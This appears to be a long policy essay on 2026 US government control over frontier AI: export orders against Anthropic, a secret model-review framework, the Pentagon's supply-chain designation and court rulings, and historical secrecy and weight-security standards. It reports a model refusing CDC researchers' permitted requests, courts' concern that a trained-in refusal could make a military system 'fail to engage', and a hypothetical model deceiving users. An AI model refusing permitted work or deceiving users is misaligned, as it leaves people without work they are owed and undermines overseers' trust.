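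On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left the main legal question unsettled. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department can therefore take a leading model off the market in an evening, without formal review by other agencies.

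R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a good argument about models whose weights anyone can download, but it is less convincing about Fable, because one company controlled all access to the model and could switch it off.

### Approved partners and an unpublished framework

On 26 June, before it withdrew the order completely, the department allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as part of a shift from controlling the technology to controlling who may use it.

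OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without a formal order. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to the partners on 26 June and launched it more widely on 9 July.

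Also in July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. Section 2(d) of the executive order had called for such a body to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, and gave it no role in choosing AI companies' customers. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government would have to approve which partners received Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions.

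On 4 August the White House showed a draft of the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it did not plan to publish it. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

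Some of the contents reached the press anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework applied to closed models that were state of the art and posed national security risks, but a source told her that it did not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would hold a model in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees would have limited access. This could address a gap, because a model can do harm inside a company before its release. It would also give officials some control over the company's internal work.

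The framework exempts models with open weights, which include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. An American review could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, but the exemption also applies to American open models with the same hacking ability as a covered model. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

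Critics disagreed about what should replace the framework. Thierer called it a "de facto licensing regime" and objected to its burden as well as its secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan wanted Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight.

The NSA wanted more access than the order provided for. On 27 August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This might mean using a company's ordinary service or running its model on government computers. The agency also wants models for its own work, so not all of this access would be for safety testing. Kosiba would not say whether the voluntary scheme was running yet, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

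In December, reports suggested that the NSA's role had grown much larger. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because China might steal it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that officials have rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks Trump almost certainly chose Clayton, who oversees the NSA, to lead the administration's new AI task force partly because of the agency's role in AI safety.

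### How voluntary is it?

A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The executive order supports this, since a developer that declines a review breaks no rule in it. OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before the order to Anthropic, so it was not simply reacting to that order. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had stopped its encryption work, which suggests that at least one may have felt able to refuse.

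But the administration's own words are hard to reconcile with the claim that it approves nothing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A source told Axios that Lutnick also wanted to be sure the relevant parts of government had approved GPT-5.6. If VandeHei is right that officials have rejected models, they have gone further than approving them. He does not name the models or say what happened to developers who objected, so his claim needs more confirmation than the public statements do.

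The reviews are voluntary in law, but HSF Kramer asks how voluntary they can be after what happened to Anthropic. A company might well win in court against a similar order, but a lawsuit can take months, and a new model may be the best on the market for only a few months. Officials can therefore make a company comply by using a power that a court might later reject, so refusing a review is risky for a company with a valuable model to launch.

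Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to create a proper framework. The present arrangement gives officials much of the power to block releases, but without published standards.

### How far control has gone

The government is not known to own any share of OpenAI or Anthropic. It has gained considerable influence over when they release their best models and who can use them first, but much less over what they train. Its request that companies pause encryption research went further, because it concerned the research itself, but it covered only one line of work. There is no public evidence that the government sets the aims of the companies' training.

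Secrecy has grown too, but it mostly covers what the government does, so this is closer to secret regulation than to a secret programme. The government has classified the test for covered models and has not published the framework, and officials have reportedly rejected models without announcing it. The companies still advertise their models and sell them to the public.

The events of 2026 look more like soft nationalisation than a sudden takeover. Officials added controls in response to particular alarms, first over Mythos, then over Fable's safeguards and later over encryption. They used existing powers and informal requests, and Congress passed no licensing law. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how separate enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule, before anyone has designed one.

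The prediction was less accurate about the pace of AI. The Convergence researchers expected Washington not to slow frontier development unilaterally while competing with China, although they allowed for exceptions where a capability was very risky and brought little advantage. In 2026 the administration delayed leading models even as Chinese laboratories were catching up. The government also relaxed or limited some controls. The department withdrew its order to Anthropic after 18 days, and the framework exempted open models.

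The prediction is also easy to confirm, because almost any measure short of a takeover counts in its favour. Those measures could also be early steps towards the merger that Aschenbrenner expects by 2028. The evidence for a merger would be stronger if officials decided which training runs could begin. The August framework did not go that far. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were almost ready to launch, rather than early versions.

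## Who decides how a model may be used: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order in June 2026 was about who could use Anthropic's models. Separately, the company had been arguing with the Pentagon since the previous autumn about how the military could use them. That dispute went to two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year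 Pentagon contract.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. Analysts could use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects a target, determines that it meets the rules for an attack, and fires.

These two limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic delivers a finished model, and the Pentagon or one of its contractors runs it. The company cannot read the military's questions, alter the model or switch it off. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

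In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into policy. His AI strategy, in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

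### What each side had to say for itself

The Pentagon first appeals to democracy, arguing that a contract that forbids something the law allows replaces Congress's judgement with the supplier's. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress passes, but they don't elect the head of a software company.

There is also a practical argument that a commander under missile attack can't wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government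 and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical tools keeping control over lawful military uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said he was refusing to supply Claude for two purposes, autonomous weapons and surveillance, as any seller may, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Anthropic had concluded from its testing that Claude could not do this work reliably, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but until recently it lacked the staff to piece them together for a whole population.

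The engineering objection seems the stronger of the two for now, but it will weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. The objection to surveillance will last longer, but it is a claim about what the law should say, and a company is an odd body to decide that. The Pentagon's position also has a gap here, because in practice "lawful" often means whatever the executive branch's own lawyers think is lawful, and judges seldom see classified surveillance.

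Had the Pentagon simply bought from somebody else, there would have been little to take to court.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock that Friday. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

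Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his announcement would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

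The formal designation was dated 3 March and rested on two laws. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that no domestic company was known to have been designated under either. On 4 March, with the designation already signed, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they remained in force.

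### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in California. She issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which suspended the measures while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that he had no legal basis for it. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the government produced nothing to rebut it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might hide something harmful in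 a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The law at issue, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin read this as aimed at covert attacks, and thought a supplier did not become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on terms.

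She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. According to Michael's memo, the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". And she found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and left it free to end its contracts by lawful means.

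### Essential or dangerous?

Lin saw a contradiction between Hegseth's two threats. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet three days later Hegseth announced that the company was a danger to it. Other officials were also inconsistent. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA had begun to deploy the model.

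The two positions are hard to reconcile if the danger is sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply software for a war, but they fit together much better if the government feared depending on the company. A buyer can consider a product vital and still find the seller's conditions intolerable, and those conditions matter more when the product is vital. Michael later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. But his March memo was about a hostile company and hidden back doors, so Lin had good reason to hold the government to that rationale.

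### The Washington case

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The United States was then at war with Iran, and the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

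At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Her two colleagues worried more about the technology. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation over Henderson's dissent.

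The two courts were applying different laws to almost the same facts.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
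| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Outcome | Lin struck the designation down | The court upheld it |

Katsas's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depends largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the reason for the training. Katsas wrote that there was no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", in a passage quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

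By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates. Anthropic could build its contractual limits into the next version, and a defence system that depended on Claude might then, in Katsas's words, "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

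The evidence that this might happen was thin. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin found no record of what the executive's concern was or of any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

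Still, the majority's worry is reasonable as a matter of engineering. Tests can show that a model cooperates in the situations the testers thought of, but not in every situation that could arise in a war. But this is true of every supplier's model, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. By the majority's reasoning, Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons would also count as manipulation.

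The 2018 law does not let the Pentagon exclude a supplier for that alone. Hegseth also had to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Hegseth made those findings himself, and the judges asked only whether they were reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour.

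Henderson thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not meant to cover an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. They acted only when he rejected their terms, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This sequence is good evidence that his opinions alone did not provoke them. It is weaker evidence about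 whether they were reacting to his refusal or his public criticism, because he rejected the terms and criticised them in the same public statement on 26 February. Michael's memo suggests that both the publicity and the refusal mattered.

The Pentagon had also skipped the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. The majority considered this harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but Lin had thought an earlier conversation could have cleared up Michael's mistake about how Claude works.

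On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full appeals court. It argued in its petition that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

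Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it, but it cannot enforce the wider boycott. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's business elsewhere in the government.

### Finding other suppliers

The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to Michael, about 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September and the Pentagon expected to finish by the end of the month. The work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system for the military, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

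He also dismissed Lin's ruling, accusing Anthropic of choosing a friendly court, and said the Washington case was more important. After winning that case, he wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

The switch shows how little one developer's refusal can achieve in a competitive market. Anthropic's limits applied only to Anthropic, and the Pentagon bought from other companies that accepted its terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on their own "safety layer", but Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March.

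Competition also made it easy for the Pentagon to turn to a rival laboratory during the dispute. If the government had merged the leading laboratories into one project, it would have had no rival to turn to when the project's scientists objected to a use of its model. Their refusal would have mattered far more, and officials would have had a much stronger reason to overrule it.

### NSPM-11

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It requires that no company be able to disable or alter a system in military use without the government's knowledge and approval. It also lets agencies end contracts over a pattern of conduct and develop AI internally. The directive has a classified annex.

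The rule about disabling systems addresses the fear in Michael's memo, but it would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic because, according to Lin's findings, Claude Gov already complied. The rule matters more for models that a company runs on its own servers. A week after the directive, Anthropic switched off Fable for every customer in one evening. Under the rule, Anthropic could not lawfully keep the power to do that to a military system without government approval.

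A good reason for such a rule is that a sudden shutdown during a battle could kill people. But a developer may also need to withdraw a model for safety reasons. If its engineers discovered, weeks after delivery, that a model had been deceiving its users, they could withdraw a commercial product at once, but they would have to persuade officials before withdrawing a military one. Those officials would know better what depended on the model, but they would probably understand the fault less well than the engineers.

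The rule covers changes to a system already in use, so it does not by itself forbid a developer from training limits into a model before delivery. The developer breaks no rule if officials know about a limit and accept it, but if they reject it, the Washington ruling lets them treat the training itself as a supply-chain risk. The government therefore decides which of the developer's proposed limits remain.

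The provision on a pattern of conduct probably adds little legal power, because federal agencies can usually end a contract when it no longer suits them. It matters because of what officials might count as a pattern. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its statements to the press and its question about an operation. A supplier that had read the memo might avoid asking further questions, even about whether the model was working properly.

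An agency that trained its own model would set the model's limits itself and would not depend on a company that could refuse its requests. To build a frontier model, an agency with permission to do this would still need chips and researchers that the companies mostly have. Adapting an existing model would be easier, but the agency would inherit some of its developer's choices.

The annex could contain further duties for companies, or exceptions to the published rules, and outsiders cannot tell which. Anthropic could fight in public because its contract terms were not secret. Amodei published his refusal, customers and rival companies' employees took sides, and Lin could quote the government's own emails. Inside a secret programme, a developer who objected to a use could still tell the officials in charge, but telling anyone else what the use was could be a crime.

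A company under contract can also leave, as Anthropic offered to do, though leaving proved expensive. In the merged project that Aschenbrenner expects, the laboratory would have no separate business to return to. Scientists there could resign, but the government would keep the weights and continue using the model they had objected to.

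## Can such a programme be kept secret?

A government that ran a secret AI programme would want to hide the programme's existence, the capability of its systems, and the weights and algorithms. It could lose one of these secrets and keep the others. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft was still secret in 1986, when a model-kit company began selling a "stealth fighter" that it called the F-19. Many people had worked out that such an aircraft existed, but the kit had the wrong shape. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in 1988.

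The existence of a big programme tends to come out because it involves many people and buildings. Its capabilities become known when the state uses them or insiders talk. Spies can steal weights and algorithms, and other researchers may discover the same algorithms independently. A government can often keep a programme secret from its own citizens for much longer than from a rival's intelligence service, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

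### Atomic espionage

Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, and in June 1943 the wartime censorship office asked American editors not to mention atomic research. One article still got through in March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* published a column by John Raper, who had been on holiday in New Mexico. He described a closed city at Los Alamos, run by Oppenheimer, where people said scientists were working on explosives. The story did not spread, and most Americans first heard of the project after Hiroshima.

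Soviet intelligence knew about the Allied work from 1941, years before Truman did. One of its best sources was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain. He began passing on British bomb research in 1941, came to America with a British team at the end of 1943, and joined Los Alamos the next summer. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had arrived at Los Alamos aged 18, had separately approached Soviet intelligence in October 1944 and described the principle behind the same bomb. Moscow feared the Americans were planting false information, so it helped to have two sources who did not know about each other.

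Fuchs and Hall could pass on so much partly because Los Alamos was less compartmentalised than the rest of the project. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss the whole problem, because he thought they would solve it faster. Vetting did not stop the two men. British security officers cleared Fuchs despite knowing about his communist connections, and Hall was a native New Yorker. Neither man spied for money. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb. An AI programme that could secure permanent dominance for its government would give some of its scientists a similar reason to leak.

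The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In 1951 a congressional committee concluded that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months, and the historian David Holloway later estimated one to two years. Some historians think the saving was smaller, because a uranium shortage slowed the programme and its head, Lavrenty Beria, used the stolen information largely to check his own scientists' work. On Holloway's estimate, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

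The Americans were slow to discover what they had lost. Army codebreakers began reading wartime Soviet messages in the late 1940s, in an operation later called Venona, and the messages led investigators to Fuchs. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The messages also identified Hall, but the government never prosecuted him, partly because a trial could have revealed the codebreaking. Historians did not publicly identify another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019. An AI programme could likewise have its weights stolen and keep planning around a lead it no longer had.

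### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, American newspapers carried the government's account of how it had built the bomb. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it at Groves's request. The Smyth Report explained fission and chain reactions and described the work at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford. It sold almost 127,000 copies in its first eight printings.

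Groves published this much to protect the rest. The project's scientists were about to return to their universities and needed to know what they could discuss. They could talk freely about anything in the report, but risked prosecution if they disclosed anything else. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, could not see at first why the Americans wanted to publish the report, but came to agree that publication might be necessary to protect the essential facts.

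Smyth and his editors allowed themselves to include what competent scientists already knew or could deduce, and anything a team of 15 could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. They left out the construction of the bomb itself and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. By that standard, an AI programme might have fewer secrets to keep than the bomb programme did, because many new algorithms fit in a short paper and a small team with enough chips can test them.

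Removing information from a document can reveal that the information is sensitive. The first printing of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, contained a sentence about waste products that can shut down a nuclear reactor. Groves had it cut from the commercial edition, and Soviet translators, who had both versions, noticed the omission.

### Codebreaking and reinvention

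Britain kept a comparable secret for much longer. Nearly 10,000 people worked for the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park by the end of the war, but the public learned what they had achieved only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published a book about it. During the war, commanders had to use the intelligence carefully to hide its source. Before attacking a convoy that the codebreakers had located, the British would often send an aircraft for the enemy to see, so that the convoy seemed to have been found by ordinary reconnaissance. A government whose secret AI had learned to break encryption would have to be similarly careful, because acting on everything it read would reveal the AI.

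Stalin knew about Bletchley all the same. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to Soviet intelligence.

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, later lost an advantage through independent discovery rather than spying. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key, an idea now known as public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the next year. GCHQ kept all of this secret and made little use of it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and the same method Williamson had found. The next year three researchers at MIT published a method essentially the same as Cocks's, and the two inventions became a foundation of internet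 security. GCHQ disclosed its earlier discoveries only in 1997, although it had been alone in knowing a practical method for less than four years.

Outsiders sometimes take longer to catch up. IBM researchers who designed a widely used American cipher in the 1970s knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published the same technique around 1990. But few people outside government worked on ciphers then, whereas many thousands now work on AI, and several companies are trying to solve the same problems. A secret AI algorithm would probably stay secret for less time than either of these did.

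### How many people can keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula for the risk that somebody talks. David Robert Grimes wanted to test beliefs such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in any year. The chance that one person keeps quiet is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *N* people do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore

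1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The lowest figure came from the NSA's surveillance of internet users, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that up to 30,000 people had known about it for six years, which gives a *p* of about 4.09 in a million.

With 5,000 people, the formula gives a 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year. With 130,000, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, it gives 41 per cent. Over five years these figures rise to about 10 and 93 per cent if each year's risk is the same. (Grimes uses a slightly different formula for longer periods, which lowers the second figure to 87 per cent.)

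These numbers look more precise than they are. Another of the three cases, a scandal at the FBI's forensic laboratory, gives a *p* 60 times as high, which would raise the yearly risk for 5,000 people from 2 to 71 per cent. All three secrets came out, so estimates based on them may not apply to secrets that people kept. Grimes also counted the NSA's whole staff, although he thought that far fewer had known about the surveillance. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were making either, so 130,000 is much too high a value for *N*.

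The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and that people don't influence one another. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, explicitly assumes that leaks are independent events. In practice, one leaker may encourage another, or a harsh prosecution may frighten everybody else. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's view that people are likely to defect from a conspiracy if they have little to lose and much to gain by doing so. Wartime codebreakers had little to gain by talking and were proud of their work. A scientist who thought that a secret AI programme was about to cause a disaster would have much more reason to talk.

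Grimes counts only leaks that expose a secret to the world, which is the worst gap in his analysis for a state worried about rivals. Fuchs and Hall told only Moscow, so by his definition they did not break the secret.

### What it would take to protect the weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) published the most widely used security scale for model weights, based on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each of the scale's five levels includes the protections of the levels below it.

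| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, strong logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on central servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Much tighter limits on access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
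| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

A secret national programme would need SL5, since it would be a top priority for the world's best spies. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

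*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with security staff from the leading laboratories, is intended to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The weights would sit in sealed enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, in buildings modelled on the government's secure facilities. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone, and two people would have to approve important operations on the weights.

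One proposed defence relies on the model's size. A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would slow a thief down even if every other defence had failed. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a 2.8-terabyte model would take about a month. The same limit would do almost nothing to protect an algorithm that fits on a few pages. RAND similarly notes that a model's architecture, the structure engineers choose before training, takes up far less space than the weights and that many more people need to know it.

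A secret programme would have an advantage over a company if it used its models only for research or intelligence, because it could keep them offline. RAND assumed that developers must keep their models online for customers, which makes isolation difficult.

A state programme could also vet its staff more thoroughly than a private company can. Thiergart and colleagues describe their background checks and monitoring as the best that private companies can do, and leave open whether these would be enough without government involvement. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that laboratories need the state's help with security. But intelligence agencies lose digital secrets too. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. Criminals and states reused them, and one helped spread the WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers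 in 150 countries.

### Inside the laboratories

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI judged that the laboratories fell far short of this standard. They interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

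Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris in an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some laboratories had dismissed their own researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all its work. Harris and Harris found that most laboratories had since improved their security, but not enough to stop a determined state.

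Readers cannot check much of this. The sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris blacked out parts of the text and were arguing for urgent government action. Insiders who worry about security may also have been more willing to talk to them. No theft of frontier weights by China has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence against their claims, since a competent spy service would try to leave no trace and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

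The laboratories' own standards lend some support to the worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic security standard meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees and broad, untargeted hacking by states. The standard did not cover attacks that a state designed specifically for Anthropic, though the company expected to need such protection later.

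The best-documented cases involve other kinds of information. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that the files described the data centres Google used to train its models. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned the engineer's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there.

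In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, after the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used its own models to help trace the device and saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights or source code. The complaint did not explain why he wanted the recordings.

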